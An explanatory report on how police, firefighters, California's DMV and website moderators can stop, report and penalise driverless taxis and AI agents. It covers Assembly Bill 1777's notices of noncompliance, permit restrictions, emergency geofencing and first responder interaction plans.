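# How police, inspectors and platform moderators can stop and penalise autonomous systems

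## What a traffic stop needs and what is missing without a driver

Police officers, firefighters, roadside inspectors and website moderators are front-line authorities, meaning they are the first who have to deal with a rule-breaker. Their powers developed for dealing with people, whom they can stop, question and fine. Companies have since released systems for public use that act without anyone in charge at the time. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, and AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, browse, buy and post on websites. When one of these systems breaks a rule, neither the company that built it nor the person who set it running is present when the officer or moderator steps in.

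In late September 2025, two police officers looking for drunk drivers in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco, saw a driverless Waymo taxi make a U-turn at the intersection in front of them. Sergeant Scott Smithmatungol, one of the officers, described the stop in Bindley's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). He said they saw the no-U-turn sign and switched on their lights, and the car pulled over. As his partner approached the driver's window, it rolled down, and a Waymo representative apologised profusely through a speaker and promised that the company would look into it. The car had no passenger, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo pulled over by San Bruno police for making illegal U-turn* (2025).

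The officers did not issue a ticket and instead told Waymo about what they called a "glitch". The department joked on Facebook that its "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). In a later statement printed in the San Mateo Daily Journal, a Waymo spokesperson said that after a review the company "took immediate steps to address this", but she did not say what the steps were.

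In a traffic stop, an officer halts the vehicle, identifies whoever answers for it, and imposes a penalty or starts the process that leads to one. A human driver makes all three possible, so police had little reason to think of them separately before. In San Bruno, officers halted the car and partly identified who answered for it. They knew which company ran the car and had one of its staff on the line, but they had nobody who, as they read the law, was answerable for the turn, and they imposed no penalty.

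### The same turn with a person at the wheel

If a person had made the turn, the officers would have used their lights, and the siren if they had to, and the driver would have pulled over. The San Bruno car also pulled over, but only because Waymo had built in that response. KTNV reports that the car was programmed to pull over for law enforcement and connect the officers to an employee. An officer stopping a driverless car therefore relies on the company's engineering instead of a driver's obedience.

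The officer next checks the licence to learn who is driving and whether that person may drive. If the driver has no licence or other proof of identity, section 40500 of California's Vehicle Code, which FindLaw reproduces, allows the officer to require a thumbprint on the ticket. A driverless car has no driver to provide either, but its number plate leads to a registered owner. In KNX News' *What do L.A. police do*, Captain Mike Bland of the Los Angeles police explains that officers there can also call a Waymo dispatch centre or send an email. Contacting the company does not by itself give the officer a defendant.

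The officer then writes the ticket, formally called a notice to appear, on a form prescribed by the Judicial Council of California (2023). Under section 40500 the officer enters the person's name and address, the plate number, the registered owner where available, the offence, and a time and place to appear. The driver signs and takes a copy. San Bruno's officers could have filled in the plate, the owner and the offence, but they had no person to cite. This matters because the notice becomes the complaint in a criminal case once the officer verifies it, according to the Judicial Council, and a criminal case needs a defendant.

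Yolo County Superior Court's *Vehicle Code — Infractions* lists a total penalty of $274 for an illegal U-turn in that Californian county. The base fine is $45, and assessments and surcharges make up the rest. San Bruno is in a different county, where the total may differ.

A conviction also puts a point on the driver's record, which remains after the driver pays the fine. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) assigns one point for any conviction related to driving safely on the highway, as it explains in *The Negligent Operator Treatment System (NOTS)*. According to Public.Law's *CA Veh Code Section 12810.5*, a driver who gets four points in 12 months, six in 24 or eight in 36 is presumed to be a negligent operator, and may lose their licence. Waymo's software has no driving licence against which the DMV could record points.

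### Who pays, the driver or the owner

Legislators can make either the driver or the owner of a car liable for a traffic violation. California's rule for U-turns at traffic signals applies to the driver, and begins "No driver shall make a U-turn" in Justia's *2015 California Code* (2015). Hussain's *Can driverless cars get tickets?* reports that, under the prevailing reading of state law at the time of the stop, officers could give traffic tickets only to an actual driver. The San Bruno officers followed that reading. Driver liability has a decent rationale, as Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn* points out, because the ticket goes to the person who committed the violation rather than to an owner who was not behind the wheel.

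Under owner liability, the registered owner pays the penalty, whoever was driving. This suits parking because a parked car is usually empty. The officer reads the plate and leaves the ticket on the windscreen, and the same procedure works on a driverless car. San Francisco issued Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, according to city figures cited in Herger's *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (2026). Maxwell's *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (2026) reports that a Waymo car drove around the city in November 2026 with a ticket still on its windscreen.

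An owner's ticket is convenient, but it gives no information about anyone's driving. Parking in a bus loading area costs $1,305 on the Yolo County list, nearly five times as much as the U-turn, but adds no points.

The obvious fix seems to be extending owner liability to moving violations, as Arizona and Texas have done. The objection that the owner may have lent the car to someone else has little force while one company owns the taxi and writes its software. A similar objection applies once private buyers own such cars, because they would pay for a turn that somebody else's engineers programmed. California's regulators already distinguish an "end user", an owner or lessee who did not make the technology, from a "manufacturer", the company that builds the technology or installs it in a vehicle. There, the manufacturer holds the permit and answers for the driving system.

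### Terms for a car that drives itself

Much of the vocabulary of driving automation helps establish who, if anyone, is driving. The definitions here come from the *Order to Adopt*, the regulations that the California DMV adopted in 2026. An automated driving system is hardware and software that together can perform the entire "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. That task includes everything a driver does in real time, such as steering, changing speed, watching the road and reacting to it, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing a destination. A passenger who enters an address in an app has therefore not driven, and an officer has no good ground for ticketing that passenger.

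The definition covers Levels 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Below Level 3, a human drives with the machine's help. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system, such as the one in Waymo's taxis, needs no such person because it can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. It works only within set conditions. A Level 5 system would work on any road and in any weather that a human driver could manage.

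The set conditions, such as certain types of road, hours of the day or kinds of weather, are called the operational design domain. If the car leaves that domain, or part of the system fails, it is meant to reach a minimal risk condition, which the DMV defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not go on. A car stopped in a traffic lane can meet this definition even if it is blocking a fire crew. Pulling over for the police is a different manoeuvre, since nothing in the car has failed.

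An officer who stops a driverless car may hear a voice from its speaker, which could belong to a remote driver, a remote assistant or customer support, all of which the DMV counts as remote jobs. A remote driver steers, brakes, accelerates or shifts gear in real time. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, gives it a revised goal, or alerts it that it should fall back to a minimal risk condition, while the software continues to drive. The regulations reserve the word "driver" for a natural person who drives or physically controls the car when it is out of autonomous mode. Under that definition, which postdates the San Bruno stop, a car that makes a U-turn under its own software has no driver, either in the car or at a distance.

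### Correcting a driver and correcting a fleet

Even if the officers had found a way to write the $274 ticket, it is unclear what it would have achieved. A fine and a point are meant to change how one person drives. Waymo's cars share their software, so if the San Bruno turn came from a software fault, other cars could repeat it at similar junctions. Fortune (2025) reported a more serious repeated violation in Texas, where officials documented at least 19 incidents in one school year of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, including while students were getting on or off. Waymo responded with a voluntary software recall. One update can correct thousands of cars if it works.

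The fine in Yolo County for passing a school bus with its signals flashing is $813. Nineteen such tickets would come to $15,447, which a subsidiary of Alphabet would hardly notice. Parents needed the software corrected. A penalty on a fleet, unlike one on a driver, therefore has to make the company find the cause and repair it in every vehicle, and preferably prove that the repair holds. San Bruno's police received only an apology and, through the press, an assurance.

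Some violations may result from design choices rather than faults. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", because overly passive ones disrupt a busy city. A Waymo stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will now cross a double yellow line to get round it, as a human driver would. Smithmatungol and his partner were discussing how human the cars' driving was becoming when the U-turn happened. Ludwick would not comment on specific incidents, so it is unclear whether the turn was a bug or a by-product of the new assertiveness. The difference matters for penalties, because a company that decides how strictly its whole fleet treats a rule can budget for small fines. But Ludwick makes a fair point that road rules can conflict (a driver must not cross the line, and must not obstruct traffic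 either). Heavy fines for every technical breach might bring back cars that wait behind stopped delivery trucks.

Points would also work badly for a fleet. Waymo had reported 100 million driverless miles by December 2025. At 10,000 miles a year, one person would need 10,000 years to drive that far. If the DMV counted the whole fleet as one driver, the fleet would probably reach four points in 12 months however well it drove. The Vehicle Code makes a small allowance for differences in mileage between human drivers, which the DMV must consider at a hearing on negligent-operator status, but the rule wasn't designed for differences this large.

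The nearest equivalent to suspending a licence is an operational restriction, a regulator's limit on where and when a company may operate, or on how many vehicles it may use. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the California DMV ordered Waymo's cars off the state's freeways in November 2026 after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. The DMV based the order on a finding of imminent hazard, which its regulations define as an operating condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the cars keep operating before an investigation can finish. A company can also lose its permit on the same finding, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

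Such an order applies to every car at once, and a roadside officer has no power to issue one. The officer sees one turn at one junction and cannot tell an isolated mistake from a fault in the whole fleet. Finding a pattern requires collecting reports from many towns, and the DMV could use California's notices of noncompliance to do this.

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as browsing, buying or posting, with little step-by-step instruction. Its agent operator is the person or organisation that sets it running and gives it its task. A moderator who sees an agent misbehave can often block its account at once, without learning who operates it. But the block applies only to that site, and the agent may keep running on its operator's machine and return under another name. Anyone who wants to warn or fine the agent operator must first find out who it is. The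 San Bruno officers did not have to do this, because a Waymo has a licence plate and belongs to a company that could lose its permit, whereas an account may give the moderator only a username.

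## California's notice of noncompliance

When the San Bruno officers stopped a Waymo in September 2025, California had already passed a law allowing police to issue a notice of noncompliance to a driverless car's manufacturer, but it had not taken effect. Police have been able to issue these notices since July 1, 2026. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* treats them as tickets, and the California DMV's press release *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) likewise says police can "cite" companies. But a notice is a report to the DMV, the regulator, about one car on one occasion. It carries no fine and does not lead to court, so any consequences depend on what the DMV does with it.

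### How a citation became a report

Assemblymember Philip Ting introduced Assembly Bill 1777 in January 2024, and his first plan was much closer to a ticket. Under the May 16 version (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 1777*, 2024), an officer would have cited the manufacturer whenever the automated system was driving, even with somebody in the driver's seat. That person would have received the citation only if the system was off. The permit holder could have contested a citation. If it lost, and a technical or software error had caused the violation, it would have had 60 days from the conviction or judgment to fix the error.

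The 60-day duty suited a fleet well because a conviction would have ended in a software repair. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that an earlier draft also let the DMV restrict a company's area, hours or road types, but the May version did not.

The Assembly passed the bill on May 21, 2024, according to FastDemocracy's *Autonomous vehicles*. The Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, then opposed it. Its director of governmental affairs, Jasperson (2024), explained in *Assembly Bill 1777 (Ting), as amended August 23, 2024* that traffic court penalties are designed for individuals. Courts make people pay through licence suspensions, wage garnishment, tax intercepts and bank levies, and the council doubted that these would work on a manufacturer. It also feared that citations would go to the wrong address. A company might then unknowingly miss its court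 date while the car kept breaking the same law and unpaid fines accumulated.

Some of this seems overstated, since companies have addresses and bank accounts. The council argued more convincingly that a criminal court is a slow way to tell a company about a malfunctioning car. But it assumed that every violation by a driverless car is a malfunction, which does not fit a company that has deliberately made its cars more assertive.

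The council asked for an administrative process at the DMV instead. Legislators removed the courts' role from the bill on August 23, and the council withdrew its opposition five days later. The Senate passed the bill on August 30, and the governor signed it on September 27.

Jasperson objected to using traffic court, not to making companies pay. Legislators could have let the DMV impose fines itself, as other regulators do, but they replaced the citation with a notice that carried no penalty. The 60-day repair period began only after a conviction, so the notice did not trigger that either. The Office of Assemblymember Ting (2024) presented the notice mainly as a source of information, arguing that with enough reports the DMV could track how safely the cars were driving and adjust companies' permits.

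The new law left the details to the DMV, according to the enacted text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)*. Police could not issue notices until the DMV had adopted its rules, which took 19 months. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records three rounds of public comment between April 2025 and February 2026, and the rules became final on April 28, 2026. Section 228.42 covers cars in commercial service, and section 227.68 covers cars that companies are still testing.

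### What the officer has to write

Section 228.42 allows a peace officer to issue a notice after observing an alleged violation of the Vehicle Code or of a local traffic ordinance adopted under it. Peace officers include city police, sheriff's deputies and the highway patrol. A resident who films a driverless car running a red light cannot issue a notice but can send the video to the DMV, which may question a company based on a credible public report.

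The notice goes on a DMV form called OL 325. The California DMV requires at least six items on it:

1. confirmation that the autonomous technology was engaged
2. the alleged violation
3. the date
4. the time
5. the location
6. the car's licence plate number

The officer does not have to describe the traffic or record whether anybody was nearly hit. The summary of the enacted bill on Plural Policy, a site that tracks legislation, includes only five of the items, all of them easy to supply. The DMV seems to have added the confirmation, which is the hardest item to get right.

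An empty driver's seat is good evidence that software was driving, but a person could have been steering remotely. An officer beside the car can ask the company's employee over the car's voice link. The company's first responder interaction plan, which tells police and fire crews how to deal with its cars, must explain how to recognise autonomous mode. State law also requires a cabin indicator that shows when the technology is engaged. But the officer sees the indicator only after the stop, and needs to know what was driving at the junction a minute or two earlier. The employee may know, but may also have a reason to protect the company, which is accused of the violation.

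It is harder to tell whether the system was driving when a person is in the driver's seat. One company has a permit for a Level 3 car, which needs a human ready to take over, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. If such a car runs a red light, the human can blame the software and the manufacturer can blame the human. The car's logs should settle the dispute, but section 228.42 lets only the DMV demand them. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* explains that the department defined "autonomous mode" partly to help first responders dealing with a car. The definition is clear (the system is performing the dynamic driving task), but an officer can't directly observe whether a car meets it. The officer will probably rely on the empty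 seat and the employee's word, and leave the DMV to correct any mistake.

### A red light on a Monday night

Suppose a driverless taxi runs a red light at 9 p.m. on Monday, February 1, 2027. A police officer behind it switches on the patrol car's lights, and the taxi pulls over. The officer uses the voice link to give their name, their department and the reason for the stop. Section 2806.5 of the Vehicle Code requires officers to state the reason at any traffic stop. The officer then fills in the form.

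At 9:15 p.m. the officer puts the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers, in the place identified in the company's interaction plan. If the company has sent somebody to the scene, the officer may hand it to that person. According to the California DMV's memo to the industry, *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer may also tell the remote staff that a notice is coming. The taxi can then drive away.

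The company must file the notice with the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, but section 228.42 doesn't define receipt. If the company receives the notice when the officer puts it in the car, the deadline is 9:15 p.m. on Thursday. If the company receives it only when an employee finds it as the taxi returns to its depot at 6 a.m. on Tuesday, the deadline is 6 a.m. on Friday. The enacted bill, according to Plural Policy's summary, counted the 72 hours from when the notice was issued but let the DMV choose a different period, and the DMV chose to count from receipt.

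The difference is only a few hours if staff check the compartment every night. But paper in a closed compartment is easier to miss than the parking ticket on the windscreen of Maxwell's Waymo, and if nobody checks, the company could argue that its 72 hours have not begun. An officer can make that argument much harder to make by announcing the notice over the voice link, which the company may well record.

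The officer can also mark the notice for priority review, which shortens the company's deadline to 24 hours. In the example, the notice would be due at 9:15 p.m. on Tuesday, or at 6 a.m. on Wednesday if it counts as received only when someone finds the paper. To mark a notice this way, the officer must reasonably believe that the driving presented "a clear or potential danger or risk of injury to others". This is an easy standard to meet, and running a red light with other traffic nearby should meet it.

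After receiving the notice, the DMV reviews the incident, investigates if necessary and decides what the company must fix, DMV spokesman Groveman told the Miami Herald. Section 228.42 lets the department demand technical data, including the car's speed, its braking and steering commands, and camera footage marked with the objects the software was tracking. The department can also demand audio and video of the stop, which would show what the officer and the remote employee said to each other.

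The DMV also has a broader tool, the Preliminary Information Notice, which is a formal set of questions to a manufacturer. A notice of noncompliance is one of the listed reasons for sending it. The company must make a good-faith effort to answer within a reasonable time, but the DMV may set a shorter deadline if it believes an imminent hazard may exist. The regulations list running a red light as an example of driving that may justify a shorter deadline. Suppose in this case the DMV sends its questions on Wednesday, February 3, and asks for answers by Monday, February 8.

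The company may have to list every incident of the same type, along with the software version, the causes, and what it has done to prevent another. This is the most valuable part of the process, because the list could show something a ticket would not, such as that cars with the same software ran ten other red lights.

But the company searches its own records for the answer, and the DMV may have few ways to check that the list is complete. The rules are stricter for collisions: cars must store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a crash, and companies must preserve it for three years. Section 228.42 sets no such period when a car runs a red light without crashing, so the DMV would be wise to request those records quickly.

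### The same red light without a stop

Suppose the officer is on foot when the taxi runs the light and cannot stop it. The officer notes the plate, the time and the place. Confirming that the software was driving is harder, because the officer only glimpsed an empty seat at night and has no voice link. An officer in doubt could call the company before completing the form.

The officer cannot leave the notice in the car, so they have 72 hours from the incident, until 9 p.m. on Thursday, to provide a copy to both the manufacturer and the DMV. The manufacturer's copy goes to the address in the interaction plan. The company then has 72 hours from receipt to file. If it receives its copy just as the officer's time runs out, its deadline is 9 p.m. on Sunday, six days after the violation. Priority review moves that deadline up to 9 p.m. on Friday but does not shorten the officer's.

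This route is slower in theory but more reliable, because the police notify the DMV directly. After a traffic stop, section 228.42 does not require the officer to send the DMV anything. Only the company accused of the violation must send it a copy of the notice. The rule is therefore weakest when the officer has done the most work by stopping the car, speaking to the company and completing the form on the spot.

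The Assembly's background paper raised this problem in June 2026, noting that police need not give the DMV a copy and that it was unclear how they could check whether the company had filed one. The paper did not mention that officers must send a copy when there has been no stop. The DMV's memo to manufacturers also omits the officer's copy to the department, and tells companies only that the notice will come to their listed address.

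The memo warns that a company that misses the 72-hour or 24-hour deadline may have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked. But the DMV can punish a company for withholding a notice only if it learns that the notice existed, which would require someone to compare police records with the department's files. Officers could solve this by also sending the DMV a copy after a stop. Section 228.42 doesn't prevent this, and a police chief could make it routine without waiting for a new law.

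### What the DMV can do to a permit

In the example, the company answers on February 8 and the DMV must decide how to respond. A single red-light violation is not on the list of grounds for suspending a permit. The DMV may suspend or revoke a permit if it has good cause to find an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury, and it may act at once if the vehicles' performance poses an imminent hazard. It can also act if a company broke the reporting rules, failed to answer a request for information or gave misleading answers. A company could therefore lose its permit for how it handled a notice, even if the original violation was minor.

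Until 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. By the Assembly paper's count, it had acted against just two companies since it began authorising driverless testing and service. One was Pony.ai, whose test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. A tiny rounding discrepancy had triggered a false location error that shut down the software, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The DMV revoked the permit, and by late 2022 it had allowed the company to test again with a safety driver. The other was Cruise, which agreed in August 2023 to halve its fleet after its cars had blocked emergency crews. The DMV had to negotiate that cut because it could not order it.

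The 2026 rules provide that power through operational restrictions, which can also rule out types of road or weather, or require a person on board. For the taxi in the example, the DMV might keep the fleet away from junctions with a certain type of signal. The company can have the restriction lifted if it submits data on how it has dealt with the problem and the DMV is satisfied. The restriction partly replaces the abandoned 60-day duty. It sets no deadline for the repair, but it gives the company a commercial reason to hurry.

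The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke a permit by ordinary or immediate order, and the company's position depends a good deal on which it uses.

| | Order with 30 days' notice | Immediate order |
|---|---|---|
| Typical ground | Unreasonable risk, or failure to answer the DMV | Imminent hazard, or misrepresented safety information |
| Takes effect | 30 days after written notice | At once |
| Company's time to request a hearing | 10 days, if it wants the hearing before the order takes effect | 5 days |
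| DMV's time to hold the hearing | Before the order takes effect | Within 21 days of the request |
| The order in the meantime | Not yet in force | In force |

Section 228.22 also allows ordinary restrictions for problems that do not justify a full suspension, and it sets no notice period for them.

Suppose the company answers on February 8 that its taxis ran a few more red lights, and the DMV finds an unreasonable risk. If the DMV gives notice of suspension on February 10, the suspension takes effect on March 12. To get a hearing before then, the company must request one by February 20. If the DMV has not held the hearing and decided by March 12, it must postpone the suspension, so the taxis keep running until it decides.

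If the answer instead shows that the taxis are running red lights across the city, the DMV might find an imminent hazard and suspend the permit on February 10. The company could request a hearing as late as February 15, and the DMV would then have until March 8 to hold it. The taxis would stay off the road throughout, and at the hearing the company would have to show why the suspension should end. The order that took Waymo's cars off the freeways was an immediate restriction, in force from November 11, 2026, as Paoletto reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

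Under either procedure, the DMV's director, or a department officer or employee appointed by the director, conducts the hearing, so the department is the first to judge its own order. Section 228.42 gives the company no hearing or other procedure for contesting the notice of noncompliance itself. The company can send the DMV its version of events, but no one has to rule on whether its vehicle ran a red light, as a court would if a human driver pleaded not guilty.

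### Whether a permit threat can replace a fine

Long before the first notice was possible, the trucking magazine Land Line reported critics' objection that the law did not specify what would happen to a company that received a notice or failed to report one. The DMV's memo has since answered the point about reporting. The Assembly's paper repeated the rest of the complaint after the rules became final, stating that no penalties were specified for a notice and that it was unclear what, if anything, the DMV would do with one.

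The omission looks stranger because the owner of a driverless taxi pays a fine if it overstays at the kerb but pays nothing if it runs a red light, which is far more dangerous. The officer may also never learn what came of the notice, because section 228.42 requires neither the company nor the DMV to report back. Police who never see a result may reasonably decide that notices are not worth their time, and the DMV would then lose the data that the law was meant to provide.

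The reply is that a company cares far more about its permit than about a fine. Groveman made a version of this argument to the Miami Herald, saying that the manufacturer is "the entity responsible for correcting the behavior" because the cars run on its combined hardware and software. On this view, money is irrelevant because the DMV needs to reach the people who can change the software, and it can stop their business if they refuse.

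San Francisco's parking tickets support this reply's point about fines. Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) puts the cost of Waymo's tickets from January 2025 to mid-July 2026 at $957,008, or about $115 each. By September 2025 the company was making more than a million passenger trips a month in California, according to the Assembly's paper. At that rate, the fines come to about five cents a trip. Waymo received 589 tickets in 2024 and 4,178 in 2025. Its fleet was growing quickly, so the increase doesn't prove that the fines had no effect, but they evidently didn't stop the cars from parking illegally. A fine for running a red light would have to be much larger than a human driver's, or rise steeply with repeat violations, to matter to a company of this size.

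The claim about permits is convincing for serious failures. Cruise lost its driverless permits in 2023, never got them back, and no longer runs taxis. The claim is less convincing for routine violations. The DMV is unlikely to suspend a fleet that carries over a million people a month because one car ran one light, and the company knows this. The threat is more believable now that the DMV can restrict a fleet's operations instead. But a human driver with three points knows that a fourth within a year may mean losing their licence, whereas section 228.42 sets no number of notices at which the DMV must act, so a manufacturer cannot tell how many will lead to a penalty. Publishing a threshold, adjusted for the miles a fleet drives, would probably do more to make companies take notices seriously than a fine of a few hundred dollars.

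Regulators can also combine permits with fines, as California's legislators have since accepted for one kind of misconduct. Senate Bill 1246, which became law on September 30, 2026, lets city attorneys and county counsel sue manufacturers over specified violations, and the civil penalties go to the city or county that brings the case (CalMatters, *SB 1246*, 2026). The penalties apply when a driverless vehicle blocks first responders in an emergency for more than 30 minutes (Conklin, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, 2026). The maximum penalty is $10,000, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). Conklin, who lobbies for California's cities, argued that taxpayers should not pay to move stalled cars.

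The new law takes effect on July 1, 2028, and will let local governments penalise a company without waiting for the DMV. An officer dealing with a red-light violation will still have only the notice. A city attorney will have to bring a civil action for each penalty, which takes far more work than writing a ticket. $10,000 is a small sum for a large company, though a public lawsuit over a blocked fire engine might hurt it more than the money.

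As of early December 2026, five months after police could first issue notices, neither the California DMV nor any police department appears to have published a count of notices, a list of the agencies that issued them, or any outcomes. Companies must report notices to the DMV, so it should be able to produce a total. That total would include notices that officers sent directly to the DMV, but it would miss any that a company received after a traffic stop and did not forward.

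## California's rules for stopping and moving a driverless car

Assembly Bill 1777 created notices of noncompliance, which deal with violations after they happen. It also covers situations where a driverless car must be moved at once, such as when a firefighter finds a driverless taxi blocking a hydrant. Section 38751 of the Vehicle Code, which the bill added and FindLaw reproduces, took effect on July 1, 2026. It lets police, fire crews and dispatchers reach a company's staff quickly, have a car stopped or moved, and keep a whole fleet out of an area. Most of this works only if someone at the company answers and the car still has a signal.

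### Thirty seconds to reach a person

Whenever a company has a driverless car on a public road, it must run an emergency telephone line that is free to public agencies, and staff must answer within 30 seconds. Each car also needs a two-way voice device that lets a responder beside it reach the same kind of employee within 30 seconds of asking. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), reports that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, offered its voice link before the deadline and that the city's responders have used it.

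Whoever answers must have "situational awareness" of the car. Neither the statute nor the regulations define this term, but it presumably means knowing where the car is and what is around it, which an ordinary call centre would not know. For the telephone line, the statute requires awareness of all autonomous vehicles on public roads. No one person could manage that for a fleet of thousands, and the California DMV sensibly narrowed the requirement to the car in question.

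The employee must be able to immobilise the car, let the responder move it, or make it move as the responder directs. Because the list uses "or", a company might argue that it needs to provide only one of these abilities. The California DMV partly closed that gap in section 227.40, which requires every remote assistant to be able to stop the car in its path and keep it there. During a traffic stop, the assistant must obey the officer and must not make the car move until the officer says so.

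The 30-second limit covers only how quickly the company must answer. The rules set no limit on how long it may then take to move the car, or to send somebody if it cannot. SFMTA reported that San Francisco's crews have waited as long as 90 minutes for a company's field staff. The California DMV had planned to make permit applicants state the response times, locations and numbers of their retrieval staff. According to its statement of reasons, it dropped the idea after commenters said that these details change too often.

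### The first responder interaction plan

An officer may meet a company's cars for the first time in the middle of an emergency. Section 227.42(i) therefore requires each company to publish a first responder interaction plan, and the same requirement applies to cars in commercial service. The plan must cover at least:

- where, when and in what conditions the cars operate, and how to identify them
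- the emergency number, how to use the voice device, what the remote staff do, and the company's address
- how to approach a car safely, recognise autonomous mode, switch it off and check that it is off
- where to find the registration, permit and insurance papers
- how to get the car out of traffic, and how to arrange a tow
- how to tell whether anyone is inside and help them out, including where rescuers may cut the bodywork
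- how to disconnect the power and deal with a fire

The company must review the plan at least once a year and update it in light of incidents such as traffic stops. The DMV first proposed quarterly updates, but it agreed with companies that these would be a burden and that responders might not know which version was in force. The second objection is a good one, since a firefighter with an old version could look for a switch in the wrong place. But a company can change its cars a great deal in a year. If a change materially affects how responders deal with the cars, the company must send a revised plan to the DMV and the highway patrol before operating the changed cars. Local fire and police departments receive the web address and have to check it themselves.

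Companies must also train responders regularly in the areas where they operate. The training covers collisions, traffic stops and cars stuck in a live lane. Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 responders in person at over 150 agencies. It has also produced an online course with the Governors Highway Safety Association, which says the course is for police, firefighters, medical crews and tow-truck operators. The number of people trained is weak evidence of how many could still move a car two years later.

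Crews in a city with several fleets also have to learn several plans. In comments on the DMV's first draft, SFMTA (2025) asked for a working group of officials and responders that could, among other things, help standardise the plans. The DMV has standardised the topics these plans cover, but each company still writes its own instructions.

### One stop, step by step

Waymo's *California Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2024) predates the July 2026 rules but covers many of the same topics. It is written for trained responders dealing with the company's Jaguar I-PACE taxis and includes rescue information from the carmaker. A general edition, Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), introduces the company's support staff and toll-free hotline before explaining the batteries and the car's other hazards.

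To pull over a driverless taxi, an officer switches on the patrol car's lights. Companies must certify that their cars detect and respond to emergency vehicles as the Vehicle Code requires, so the taxi should pull over. If it keeps going, the officer can have a dispatcher call the company's hotline and ask the staff to stop it. The car will then stop in its current path, which may be a traffic lane.

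An officer can make sure a human-driven car stays still by asking the driver to turn off the engine and step out. With a driverless car, the officer has to get close to see the cabin indicator, which does not show whether the car will stay stopped. An earlier draft of the rules required a signal, readable from outside, that showed responders when the car would stay stopped. The DMV removed this requirement, reasoning that state law required only the cabin indicator and that vehicle design was a federal matter.

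SFMTA objected that an officer now has to approach a car to find out whether it is safe to approach. It reported that firefighters at one overturned vehicle put up barriers because they could not tell whether five or six driverless cars nearby would move. State law now allows turquoise exterior lamps to show that a car's automated system is engaged. These would help an officer recognise a driverless car, but would not show whether a stationary one is about to move, because the system can be engaged while the car is stopped.

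The officer contacts an employee through the voice device or the hotline, identifies the car, and asks the employee to immobilise it. Waymo sends police matters to a specially trained Emergency Response Team in the United States, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The officer then has to rely on the employee's word that the car will stay put, because there is no independent way to check from the kerb.

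The officer may want a window or door open to talk to a passenger or reach the car's papers. If the car is locked, the officer has to ask the staff again.

The simplest way to move the taxi is for the employee to give the software a new destination, such as a side street, and let it drive there. If that fails, a responder can drive the car if it has ordinary controls, usually with help from remote staff, or call a tow truck. The Emergency Response Team coordinates any towing. Waymo's general guide covers how to keep the car from rolling away and how to disconnect its 12-volt and high-voltage batteries.

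A human driver could do most of this within a minute of the officer asking, but with a driverless car the officer may need an employee's help at every step after the first.

### Keeping a fleet out of an area

An emergency geofencing message tells a company to keep all its cars out of a marked area, which the rules call an avoidance area, so that a crew fighting a large fire does not have to deal with each arriving taxi separately. Police officers, firefighters, medical crews and dispatchers may send one, and the statute leaves the list open to other emergency officials. The sender can identify the place by street address, intersection, coordinates or any other customary method, and can use any commonly available means of communication. The emergency must be sudden and unexpected, so a parade planned months ahead would probably not qualify.

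An official who wants to send geofencing messages must first notify the company, which then has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to provide the necessary information. A fire department that waits until its first major fire to give notice may be unable to send the messages when it needs to. It could still call the emergency line, but the two-minute duty applies only to geofencing messages.

If the department has completed the set-up and a dispatcher sends a message about a warehouse fire at 2 p.m., the company has until 2:02 p.m. to "issue direction to its fleet" to leave or avoid the area. If it meets that deadline, a taxi boxed in behind a fire engine could still be there at 2:20 without the company breaching the two-minute limit.

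The California DMV's first draft was stricter. The deleted wording in its *Express Terms* defined an avoidance area as a place where driverless cars could not operate until the agency that sent the message allowed them back. According to the DMV's statement of reasons, commenters found this inconsistent with the statute and more demanding than Assembly Bill 1777. The department agreed and adopted the statute's wording, but did not estimate how long cars need to leave an avoidance area.

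The narrower duty, to send the instruction on time, is defensible because a company controls when it sends an instruction but not the traffic around each car. A hard deadline for leaving could also encourage hurried manoeuvres among people and hoses. But a company can meet the time limit even if its cars carry out the instruction badly, and the California DMV would then have to rely on a broader ground, such as unreasonable risk, to act against the permit. The DMV blurs this distinction in its press release by saying that any car already inside the zone "must exit" and that violations may lead to permit restrictions. The regulations set no time by which the last car must be out.

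The message must also give an initial duration, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency. If the dispatcher set a duration of 90 minutes at 2 p.m., the avoidance area would end at 3:30 p.m. unless an official extended it. Under the first draft, it would have lasted until the requesting agency gave the all-clear. SFMTA, after consulting the city's police and fire departments, argued that this requirement would burden dispatchers and crews, and the DMV restored the statute's version.

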